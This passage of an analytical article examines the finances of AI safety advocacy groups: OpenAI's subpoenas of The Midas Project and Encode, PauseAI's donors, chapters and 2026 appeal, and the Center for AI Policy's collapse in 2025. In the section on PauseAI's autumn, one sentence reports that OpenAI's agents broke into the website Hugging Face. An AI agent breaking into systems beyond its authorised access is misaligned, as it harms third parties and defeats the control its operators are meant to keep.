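Tyler Johnston started the group's campaigns in the summer of 2024 with about $25,000 and some volunteers. Within months he had pressed an AI coding company to test its systems for dangerous capabilities, helped lead a petition against OpenAI, and built a site that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The coding company responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, which was less than he had asked for. About 60 people were using the group's online activism platform.

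Johnston then asked for another $119,000 to last until the middle of 2025, and said that even $30,000 would let him hire a second full-time employee. Funders had told him that some institutions found the group hard to support because its adversarial work carried too much reputational and legal risk. He didn't think the group yet had a strong record of changing how the leading companies behave, and said he would consider closing it or changing course if that continued. SFF recommended $31,000 that year, a little more than the group had started with.

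In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, Encode and other critics during a lawsuit with Elon Musk over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence, and parties to a lawsuit can use one to obtain material from outsiders.

Futurism, citing NBC News, reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Johnston said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said that if the company had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish".

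Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy served him his subpoena. It covered his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on frontier models that later became law. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, which raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was behind it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that it was standard for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask about Musk's money, but that does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about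 a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The evidence of secret backing looks weak. Encode and the other groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected one group partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which its owners had named after the street. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, until later in the case, from inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta played in it. That order was about the offer, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to the nonprofits' documents.

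No reliable figure exists for what the subpoenas cost the groups. Encode, which then had three full-time employees, refused to hand over any documents and by October 2025 had heard nothing more. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life. The Midas Project had a more lasting problem. Johnston told an interviewer quoted by Futurism that insurers declined to cover the group after the subpoena. Without insurance, one lawsuit could force a group of that size to close even if the group won.

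The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists OpenAI's subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders are uneasy. OpenAI's lawyer said the main aim was to learn who funded the groups, so donors who want to stay anonymous have a new reason to hesitate to give.

The funders who warned Johnston about legal risk were therefore right that it existed, but it is less clear that they were right to stay away. If a subpoena can scare off a critic's donors, companies have a reason to send more subpoenas. A large funder could also pay for a lawyer far more easily than Johnston could. The Midas Project kept going despite the risk. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this and said its tests and internal experts supported its decision.

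### Funders' ties to AI companies

Some critics suspect that financial interests and personal ties influenced the funders. A pause would cost AI companies a lot of money, and several people behind AI safety philanthropy own shares in those companies or are close to people who do. One commenter on the Center for AI Policy's closure argued that a group would therefore find it harder to raise money the better it was at slowing AI down, but wasn't confident that this had affected the Center.

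Karnofsky and Moskovitz do have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother runs the company. Moskovitz has invested in it, though the size of his stake is uncertain. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, he and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they can't spend that money on themselves. But a rise in Anthropic's value would still give them more to donate, and a donor may care about that as much as other investors care about getting richer.

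Few of the critics accuse anyone of greed. A more careful claim is that funders hire people who sincerely share their outlook, and that people who trust AI companies are more comfortable in an organisation with friends and money in those companies. Williams doubts that profit plays a part. He thinks some major funders believe the companies can behave responsibly and therefore see lobbying for strict laws as premature. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, because someone with this kind of bias would experience it as an honest belief.

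Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, has funded the Center for AI Policy and campaigns to stop AI development. His case shows that a stake in an AI company does not necessarily prevent someone from funding its opponents, but one case does not rule out that such stakes influence other people.

Coefficient's record also counts against the strong version of the claim. It paid for ARI's lobbying, and its request for proposals asked for work on liability, outside audits and rules that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement". A funder that only wanted to protect its shares would have little reason to pay for any of this. The record fits the weaker version, that financial ties tip close decisions against the groups that would cost the companies most. It also fits a fear of bad publicity, since the groups that demand a halt are also the most controversial. Coefficient's internal reasons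 for particular refusals might help distinguish between these two explanations, but it rarely publishes them.

Other donors have to decide how to interpret a refusal. Michael Dickens, who avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, thought there was an 80% chance that it had bad judgement about AI policy. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* objected that even if this were true, the funder's approval would not be evidence against a group. The commenter is right that poor judgement makes a funder's choices uninformative, and that its approval would count against a group only if the funder were wrong more often than chance. Dickens also argued that groups Open Philanthropy hadn't funded needed his money more, which doesn't depend on the funder's judgement.

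## PauseAI's international organisation and its national chapters

PauseAI Global got more than half of its early income from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its total income since 2023 was €715,000, according to the 2 December 2025 version of the donor list linked from PauseAI's donation page.

| Donor | Amount | Share of €715,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | €422,961 | 59% |
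| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a survey company | €83,000 | 12% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,463 | 1% |
| All other listed donors | about €108,000 | 15% |

PauseAI Global's donor concentration is therefore about 59%. It must be higher for 2025 alone, because some of the other gifts arrived earlier. Excluding FLI's money, the group raised about €292,000 in 31 months, or €113,000 a year, and 61% of that came from Colbourn and Conjointly.

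SFF's €9,463 was worth about $10,000 at late-2024 exchange rates. It was probably a speculation grant, since several other campaign groups got speculation grants of exactly $10,000 that year. That would explain why PauseAI appears on the donor page but not among SFF's main recommendations.

Readers can't work out from the donor page how much small donors gave. Subtracting the listed gifts from the total would normally give an estimate, but the listed gifts add up to about €718,000, which is €3,000 more than the total. The group may have converted currencies at different rates or updated the list more recently than the total.

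Annual accounts could show how PauseAI is funded. The organisation promised its first annual report by the end of June 2026, but no copy appears to be public.

### Income, spending and cash

In a June 2026 funding appeal, PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the group had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. That looks inconsistent with the €715,000 on its donor page, which is about $830,000 at $1.16 to the euro, roughly the rate in December 2025. Exchange rates can't explain the gap, since €715,000 would exceed $600,000 even at one dollar to the euro. More likely, the donor page shows money received and Fournes meant spending. In that case, at least $230,000 should have been left over.

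This fits the rest of the appeal if the $600,000 covers spending up to the end of 2025. The appeal gives $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, as the minimum the group needs to keep its executive team. At that rate, $230,000 in January would last until early October, and the appeal says the money will run out in October. The match may be partly coincidence, because PauseAI Global was also paying for its British chapter until June and may have received new donations in 2026.

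Read literally, though, the $600,000 also covers the first half of 2026. In that case, the group should still have had the $230,000 in June and would have to spend about $57,000 a month, more than twice its stated minimum, to use it up by October. Alternatively, FLI may have been paying its grant in instalments, with some of the listed money yet to arrive.

The €90,000 bank balance on PauseAI's roadmap page is probably much older. The page is undated, but it lists organising director as a role the group hopes to fill. PauseAI already had one by late 2025, when it announced the director's departure in its newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. In a copy of its donation page saved in January 2025, PauseAI still said it couldn't afford full-time staff. The balance therefore probably dates from before FLI's grant, and Colbourn's gift alone could account for all of it.

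### Volunteers and the first paid team

PauseAI got by on so little money in its first two years because it paid almost nobody. Its three board members are still unpaid, and more than ten volunteers wrote code for the website. Google also gave the group $10,000 a month in free advertising. Over a year, that is worth almost as much as PauseAI's average annual income from all sources except FLI, though it can't be used to pay salaries.

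Some volunteers gave PauseAI unpaid work worth more than most donations. Fournes, who had worked on deep learning for about ten years, spent two years working full time for PauseAI without pay, mostly building the French chapter. If a fair salary for that work is €40,000 a year, his contribution was worth €80,000, about as much as Conjointly gave. A software developer who attended the group's Brussels conference in February 2026 wrote below the appeal that he quit his job afterwards and had volunteered full time since March.

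People who live on their savings cost the group very little, but they may have to stop when the money runs out. PauseAI says that young local groups sometimes ended because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away.

Volunteers also need help before they can lobby effectively. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia wrote below the appeal that he had spent about six hours on his first email to a politician and then handled the meeting badly. The staffer opened by saying that AI policy wasn't the MP's department. The chapter now gives new volunteers sample emails and sends an experienced member with them to their first meeting. Some of its advice and materials came from PauseAI Global, and a large part of a donation to PauseAI Global pays for this kind of support.

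PauseAI hired two contractors in time for its first training conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025. But around twenty people still shared the leadership, and different ones attended each meeting. In December 2025 a small paid team took over, with Fournes as chief executive and directors for organising and communications. The founder, Joep Meindertsma, remains on the board that the team reports to.

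The new team hired several country organisers, wrote a charter for the chapters and moved decision-making out of a sprawling chat server. It also introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. Before Activoice, PauseAI could not count how many people took part in a campaign.

The salaries also made PauseAI more vulnerable to bankruptcy. It spent under $600,000 in three years, an average of less than $200,000 a year, while the new team needs $300,000 just to continue. Donors other than FLI had given an average of about $131,000 a year, less than half of the $300,000.

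### The 2026 appeal

Fournes and Matilda da Rui, who is also deputy director of PauseAI UK, asked for money at three levels:

| Budget per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two PauseCons a year at their current size |
| About $1 million | An operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser and two regional organisers; bigger PauseCons; start-up money for chapters, especially in Asia |
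| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two; senior lobbyists in places such as the UK and the EU; a content team and a chief of staff; the first paid publicity campaigns; about ten times as much money for chapters |

The fundraiser was meant to ensure that PauseAI would be "never again one grant away from closing". "One grant away" is a fair description of its position, since 59% of its past income came from FLI. With only $300,000, PauseAI couldn't hire the fundraiser, so the cheapest option would leave it about as exposed to losing a grant as before.

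Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Ten times the past average is a little under $2 million a year, between the second and third levels. He based his confidence on what the group had done with little money, but a movement that grows quickly because volunteers are enthusiastic might not grow ten times faster with ten times the payroll. New volunteers were arriving faster than the organisation could train them, which is his best evidence that money was the constraint.

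One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but hadn't donated, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, where PauseAI Global has no chapters. The reader guessed, without evidence, that campaigning aimed at American policymakers was about three times as likely to lead to a treaty as campaigning in Australia. Australian volunteers replied that they could hardly lobby Congress themselves, and that a country outside the US-China rivalry could propose terms that neither power would have to treat as surrender.

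Even if the reader's guess is right, a campaign in Canberra would be worth funding if it cost less than a third as much as an equally persuasive one in Washington. The Australian chapter runs on volunteers, so its campaign might cost that little.

PauseAI US also complicated the appeal by putting PauseAI Global at risk of losing donors. One reader, whose money was mostly in a donor-advised fund, was considering PauseAI US because it is an American charity, whereas PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation. Another, who says Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has repeatedly attacked them in public, refused to give PauseAI Global any money while it shares a name with Elmore's organisation and says so little about the two groups' common history.

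### After October

Soon after the appeal appeared, Fournes replied to a volunteer that he had just heard of a significant donation that should extend the October deadline by two months. At the minimum rate of spending, two months cost $50,000. If the donation arrived, PauseAI Global could keep its staff until about the end of December 2026. If the organisation came close to running out of money, he said, it would go back to being run by volunteers.

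Interest in the cause then grew much faster than PauseAI had budgeted for. In the appeal, PauseAI had reported about 200 volunteer applications a month, or fewer than 50 a week. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which reprints a newspaper report from early October, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin, and by then the federation covered 17 countries.

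Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days. He presumably counted everyone who joined a mailing list or signed a petition, since the whole federation has only 681 volunteers.

The appeal had argued that PauseAI needed trained organisers in place before a shock like this, because a group that starts hiring afterwards will miss its chance. The surge partly supports that argument, since news about AI did bring in volunteers suddenly and without an advertising campaign, but it isn't known how many of them stayed or whether they gave money.

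PauseAI remained active in November. *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı* (2026), an interview in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, still describes Fournes as its head. On 21 November, PauseAI UK led hundreds of people through London to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

Neither report identifies who was paying for any of this. Fournes worked unpaid for two years before he became chief executive and might do so again, and the British chapter can organise a march without the international organisation. So PauseAI could have switched to its fallback plan without outsiders noticing. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that groups of this kind remained badly underfunded and that more money would help within weeks. Gates used to run a grassroots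 group and advocates for such work, and the groups themselves wrote most of the descriptions of them in that article.

### How money and control pass between the centre and the chapters

PauseAI Global supports local work in several ways. The smallest payments are *microgrants*, usually under €2,000 for a single project such as an event, a video or a survey. It had spent more than €40,000 on them by the time of the undated roadmap.

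The application rules are fairly strict for such small sums. An applicant must already have joined PauseAI and signed its volunteer agreement, and a chapter also needs a signed memorandum with the central organisation. The organising director and the chief executive decide within a month. The recipient then signs a letter stating what the project will produce and by when. They usually get the money in advance and must report within a month of finishing. PauseAI won't give a second microgrant to someone who didn't complete and report on the first.

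Microgrants don't cover regular work, but volunteers can apply for stipends to do it, and PauseAI Global may hire someone as a contractor if the work amounts to an ongoing job. PauseAI Global also gives new chapters start-up money, and it paid all of the British chapter's costs until mid-2026.

The new team set up a federation in which chapters are supposed to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke, and they must follow its charter, public positions and code of conduct. PauseAI Global is also taking ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, though it hadn't finished by June. Chapters make most other decisions themselves.

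The licence lets the centre keep some control over chapters it no longer funds. That should reassure donors who worry that a chapter might turn to violence or drift into general hostility to technology. It also creates a risk for people who give directly to a chapter, because a chapter that fell out with the centre could lose the name, website and followers their donations helped build.

All the payments described here go from the international organisation to the national chapters. Money raised by a chapter doesn't automatically fund Fournes's team, so the international organisation has to keep finding its own donors even when the movement is growing.

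### The French, British and German chapters

PauseAI France is the first chapter to fund itself. It has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. It started ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026.

Members' fees probably don't cover all of this. If a hundred people each paid €5 a month, they would bring in €6,000 a year. Employing one person for €40,000 a year would take about €33 a month from each member. Unless its fees are unusually high, the chapter must also have larger donors or grants. Members still make the chapter less fragile, because they are unlikely to all leave at once and some will also volunteer.

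PauseAI UK started looking for its own donors much later. PauseAI lists a British company, PauseAI UK Ltd, that dates from December 2023, but the chapter operated as a division of PauseAI Global and didn't ask for separate donations. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, according to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post by its main organiser. PauseAI Global agreed to cover these costs until the end of June 2026, but the chapter had no funding secured after that. In a comment on the post, the organiser said the chapter had raised about £5,000 since publishing it, enough for less than three weeks.

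PauseAI UK's finances had improved somewhat by the time of its appeal on Manifund. The chapter reported raising about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community. It had three months of runway at minimal expenditure, which implies no more than about £25,000 in the bank. If gifts kept coming in at £6,500 a month, they would cover 78% of its costs, and the reserve would last more than a year. That assumption is optimistic because a group's most committed supporters tend to answer its first appeal and may not give again two months later.

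Ending central funding saved PauseAI Global the £100,000 that the chapter lost. That is roughly $130,000, or over 40% of PauseAI Global's minimum budget. But both organisations then had to raise money in the same summer, partly from the same readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong.

PauseAI Germany's funding is less clear. The chapter relies heavily on full-time volunteers, one of whom travels to new cities to help local groups hold their first event. It has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. It gained another full-time organiser after the Brussels conference, though PauseAI doesn't say whether that person is paid. PauseAI Australia also has its own legal entity, and one of its directors says it would keep going without central money, though he would miss the support.

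### What the groups say the money achieved

PauseAI's best-documented achievement is the February 2026 march in London past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI says about 300 people took part and calls it the largest AI safety protest up to that point. The news site Transformer, which sent a reporter, also estimates 300 at the busiest moment in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* and calls the march the biggest AI protest the UK had seen. The co-organiser, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people.

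PauseAI UK says PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers, so PauseAI may have brought about 150 of the people who attended. Pull the Plug is a new group that campaigns mainly on AI's present harms. Its money comes from an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry.

After the march, participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups. PauseAI claims that people who had come because of present harms came to support the demand for a pause "of their own accord". An attendee who was considering donating disputed this. They remembered people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their worries, and nobody seeming to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction, which is why many of its donors give money.

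PauseAI UK estimates, very roughly, that attendance at its protests has doubled every seven months. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the first protest, in 2023, which Joseph Miller, the group's director, recalls only two people attending. Growth from two people to 300 in the 33 months to February would mean doubling about every four and a half months, but starting from ten people would make it close to seven. If attendance had kept doubling every seven months after February, the November march would have had about 730 people. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* and Anews both report only "hundreds", which is consistent with 730 or with a march no bigger than February's.

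The Brussels event also took place in February 2026, after PauseAI postponed it from December so that more speakers could come. About 80 volunteers from 15 countries attended the training. One of them, Didier Coeurnelle, had proposed and paid for the event, so it cost the central budget less than might be expected for its size. On the last day, PauseAI held a public conference in the European Parliament, with the main speech by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Eight members of the parliament attended.

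The most valuable result PauseAI claims from Brussels is a remark by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act. In the June appeal, PauseAI says he suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose models towards conditional restrictions on development once models pass certain capability levels. *One Year of PauseAI UK* reports a milder suggestion, that the code could be extended to cover AI that companies use internally. He may have said both, but only the first would come near a pause. A donor who wants to know how much the conference achieved would need a recording or a statement from Benifei.

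The British chapter's suggestion that it influenced Google DeepMind is also hard to check. In August 2025 the chapter published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. *Time* magazine covered the letter and established that the company hadn't given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points out this sequence without quite claiming to have caused the change. The letter and the article may well have helped, but Google could have planned to give access anyway.

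In France, the chapter's campaign on AI and jobs led to a survey reported in *Le Monde*, an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs* and, by PauseAI's estimate, more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, wrote below the June appeal that the chapter had made a real contribution to the French debate on very little money. He particularly valued its public criticism of Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic of AI risk, and thought a more formal organisation would have found such criticism difficult.

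But he noted that FLI's statement against superintelligence had won far more support than anything PauseAI had published, and he wondered whether people who agree with a pause are reluctant to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes answered that FLI has far more money and a better network. He conceded that some well-known scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground.

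## The Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025

The Center for AI Policy had most of what PauseAI Global hoped to pay for in 2026, including experienced lobbyists, a policy team and a professional fundraiser. It had also drafted a complete bill, yet it lasted about two years. Nearly all the published figures on its finances come from its own fundraising appeals, so its income is harder to reconstruct than its spending.

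### From four volunteers to ten employees

The Center opened in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who had worked on technical AI safety, ran it. The Center said in its launch post that it aimed to give the American government a "stop button for AI". Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, which would require knowing where the computing hardware was and having the legal power to shut projects down.

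The Center's first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The amount of the Lightspeed grant isn't public. The Center had applied to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the Fund's published list of both funders' grants has no entry under the Center's name (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

In an application on Manifund that year, the Center for AI Policy sought about $120,000 each for two or three analysts or communications specialists, but it raised nothing. A Manifund employee had warned that the platform, as a charity, could put only about $125,000 into lobbying over the rest of the year unless its total spending grew. Holly Elmore encouraged individuals to give directly. She pointed out that Americans who take the standard deduction lose no money when a donation isn't tax-deductible, and said she had always taken it while giving away 10% of her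 income.

The application also listed ways the project could do harm. The founders might make AI safety a partisan issue, commit blunders that hurt other groups, win a law that turned out badly, or crowd out someone who would have lobbied better. The list did not include running out of money. To make up for their inexperience, the founders had hired outside lobbyists for at least six months.

The Center made its first professional hires in winter 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Larsen left in spring 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer and the Center's legislative director, became executive director and kept his old duties.

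Green-Lowe found it easy to raise money at first. He later recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a single half-hour video call. He estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year of their pay took about one, so he hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them. The staff reached ten in January 2025, though it averaged about six over the Center's life.

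The Center's largest grant on public record is the $288,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2024. The Main Track supplied $185,000, the Freedom Track $64,000, and the simulated evaluator $39,000, so the Center had support from more than one group of evaluators. But few of them seem to have wanted to give it much more. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates where extra money would have gone. With another $5 million, the Center would have received nothing large enough to list. With another $10 million, it would have received $90,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another lobbying group, would have received $140,000 and $290,000 respectively.

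SFF listed amounts below $100,000 only if they were at least 10% of the group's request. The Center's basic request was therefore probably no more than about $900,000, so the $288,000 covered roughly a third of it or more.

By the turn of the year, the Center knew it was short of money. It reported in a Manifund appeal, *Support CAIP’s Advocacy Work in 2025*, that its funds "could get us through the first quarter of 2025". Around January, with 11 days left, the appeal was still $20,000 short of its minimum, according to the Center's comment on Manifund. The Center reached its full size that month. The appeal probably failed, since Green-Lowe later named Manifund among the places where he had sought money without success.

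### What the donors paid for

The Center's main product was a model bill. The founders' 2023 draft would have set up a federal authority to license advanced AI systems. The Center published a full version in April 2024 and a revised one, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. To appeal to Republicans, the Center shifted some of the work in the revised bill from a government agency to private auditors.

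The revised bill would require the developer of a frontier model to commission an independent audit. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it wasn't satisfied. AI companies can already hire outside evaluators, but often give them only an early version of the model and too little time. Green-Lowe argued that evaluators could insist on better access if the company legally needed their audit.

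The bill had several other parts:

- The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and identify their customers. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- A developer would share liability for a catastrophe with any business partner that helped cause it. Groups of people could sue after an AI disaster that did them at least $1 billion in tangible damage.
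- The government could act immediately against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The Center did not campaign for a pause. According to Green-Lowe, mentioning one to congressional staffers produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He agreed that an enforceable global moratorium would do more than audits to prevent extinction, but he saw no way for his group to bring one about. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause faster to enforce. Without records of who owns the chips and experts who can interpret those records, he said, the government would need at least several months to start giving companies orders.

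No one in Congress had produced anything as broad. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023 but, according to Green-Lowe, never turned it into a bill. Four other senators turned their own framework into a bill in December 2024, but it covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

The staff also held 406 meetings with congressional offices and organised 20 events, at one of which student teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to staffers. They endorsed about a dozen bills and two candidates for Congress, and sent Congress 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. Journalists quoted or featured them in 46 pieces. An outsider can check some of this work but not the parts that matter most:

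| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The Center wrote a comprehensive model bill | The text and its date were on the Center's website |
| Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills | Almost nothing, because Green-Lowe withheld the names of the offices; none of the bills passed |
| The staff held 406 meetings | Only the Center's own count is available |
| Three sponsors of bills quoted its endorsement | The press releases are public |
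| It was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening synthetic DNA | The list of endorsers is public |
| A congressman's letter to AI companies echoed its candidate survey | The wording can be compared, but similar wording doesn't prove influence |
| A federal standards agency adopted its comments on a draft | The two drafts are public, but others may have made the same comments |

Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met "about once a quarter" with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate, but 406 meetings in just under two years are too few to match that description. Congress has 535 members. If most of their offices had one such person, quarterly meetings would come to more than 1,000 a year. The Center's total is enough to see about 50 people once a quarter. Fifty regular contacts could still be valuable if they worked for the right committees, and Green-Lowe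 says many meetings were with senior staff.

Green-Lowe said the three bills failed because almost nothing got through that Congress, which he called historically unproductive. That is a fair excuse, but it leaves a donor with little evidence for judging the group's work. The edits would have strengthened a safety office, protected its officials' financial independence and given new powers to a suitable agency, and he says the offices that accepted them had real influence over AI policy. Private confirmation from even one of those offices would have been better evidence for a donor than the number of meetings.

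### A month's cash and five uncertain sources

In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the EA Forum. He gave the Center's minimum budget as $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and its cash as about $150,000, enough for just over a month. The Center had to keep some of that cash to pay for employees' unused leave and an orderly closure, so he expected to lay everyone off at the end of May if no more money came.

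He hoped for money from five places:

| Source | Obstacle | When money might come |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Strong competition | Decision in June |
| SFF | Announced limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups | September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | Late 2025, if at all |
| A private donor | Had pledged money to a planned partner charity, which was stuck at the IRS | Unknown |
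| Manifund | Dozens of competing projects | Unknown |

Even if all five had given close to the most he reasonably hoped for, the money would barely have covered the year and left nothing for 2026. None of it was likely to arrive before June. The Center would have needed about $400,000 to keep its full staff from June through August, before SFF might pay.

The Center for AI Policy's Manifund proposal, *Support CAIP’s 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, requested the same amount, up to $400,000, for three months of work to reduce the risk of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons. The money would mainly pay the core staff's salaries, along with events, travel and printing. The project had a list of bills to promote and a planned emergency exercise, but it was also a way to keep the whole organisation open. A donor who cared only about biological weapons might have preferred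 the $50,000 version, which covered an expert briefing, an exercise and a few publications.

Eight funders had already turned the Center down:

- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving
- Longview Philanthropy
- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism
- Manifund
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- Scott Alexander
- JueYan Zhang

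None of them gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of the Center's work. Some said that other groups looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't worth funding. Alexander, who also refused, had been one of SFF's six Main Track evaluators in 2024, though it isn't known whether any of the $185,000 the Center received from that track was due to him.

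### How far income had fallen

Green-Lowe wrote that the Center's funding fell by more than half in 2025. He blamed a sudden loss of reputation rather than bad planning. The Center's own figures suggest the trouble began earlier.

The Center for AI Policy reported on its Manifund page that it had received $545,000 over the previous 12 months. SFF gave $288,000 and one private donor gave $250,000, together 99% of the total. Small gifts made up the other $7,000. The page also lists an annual budget of $1.8 million, which is higher than the $1.6 million in the appeal, presumably because the appeal covered only a bare minimum without raises or new jobs.

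Those 12 months began around May 2024, but the figures include only one large private donor. If they are complete, the other donors who gave six-figure sums that year must have done so in the first few months. In that case, new private donations slowed at about the time Larsen left, well before the refusals of 2025. The Center seems to have kept hiring with money it had raised earlier.

The Center's 2025 budget came to about $160,000 a year for each of its ten employees, including a share of the rent and events. At that rate, six employees, the Center's long-run average, would cost $960,000 a year. The Center would then have spent roughly $415,000 more than it received over those 12 months, or more if the larger staff of early 2025 raised the average.

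Green-Lowe had some reason to expect more funding, since donors had been quick to give and SFF had just supported the Center from two tracks. But expanding to ten people was a large risk for a group with only enough money for one more quarter. The Center's tax returns for 2023 and 2024 should show whether its income peaked in early 2024.

### Whether the Center could have cut its costs

Green-Lowe considered a smaller staff and rejected it. His two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, so he thought losing either would mean neglecting important offices. The lobbyists needed support from a policy expert, a technical expert, people to organise volunteers and allied groups, and someone to deal with the press. When the Center had gone without some of these roles, congressional staff asked whom it represented or had consulted, and it lost credibility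 when it couldn't answer well.

He also thought the Center could not cut pay, which he said was already well below market rates for experienced people in Washington. The Center had tried offering less in 2024 and attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". He thought dismissing the fundraiser would cost more than it saved.

He was right that cutting expenses other than staff would hardly help. Salaries and health insurance took 93% of the budget, or about $1.49 million. Events took about 3%, offices 2% and other administration 2%. If the Center had stopped spending on those three in May, its cash would have lasted less than three extra days.

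The case against a smaller staff is weaker. Two lobbyists had held 406 meetings between them, far too few to cover all 785 members, committees and subcommittees, so the Center was already choosing which offices to see. With three employees and other costs unchanged, it would have spent about $560,000 a year, close to the $545,000 it had just raised. A group of that size might have kept the model bill up to date and maintained a few dozen relationships, but it could not have organised the day of action Green-Lowe planned for the autumn, which was meant to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington.

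By May, though, even deep cuts would not have kept the Center open much longer. With five employees, $150,000 would have lasted about two months, long enough to hear from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but not the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). To last until mid-September, the Center would have had to shrink to two people immediately, and paying departing staff for unused leave would have made the money run out sooner.

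The Center would have done better to stop hiring earlier. If it had kept six employees instead of ten from January to April, it would have saved about $200,000. At the lower rate of spending, the cash it had in May would have lasted until early September. That might still have been a few weeks too short, and SFF might have refused. But the Center would have had four months to look for money, and its director could have told donors that it was living within its means.

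The Center's statements differ on what would happen without new funding. On its Manifund page, the Center warned that it would have to "downsize" and slow its work considerably. In an appeal posted the same month, Green-Lowe presented closure as the only alternative to new funding.

The AI Policy Network (AIPN), another 501(c)(4) looking for money in 2025, needed at least $400,000 for the rest of the year. It spent about 65% of donations on core staff and 20% on outside lobbying firms. The Center had also used outside lobbyists when it started but later moved to permanent staff, although ending a contract with a firm is easier than dismissing and later replacing an experienced employee. AIPN's director also ran an affiliated charity that supported its work, while the Center's partner charity was still waiting for the IRS.

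### What the appeal raised

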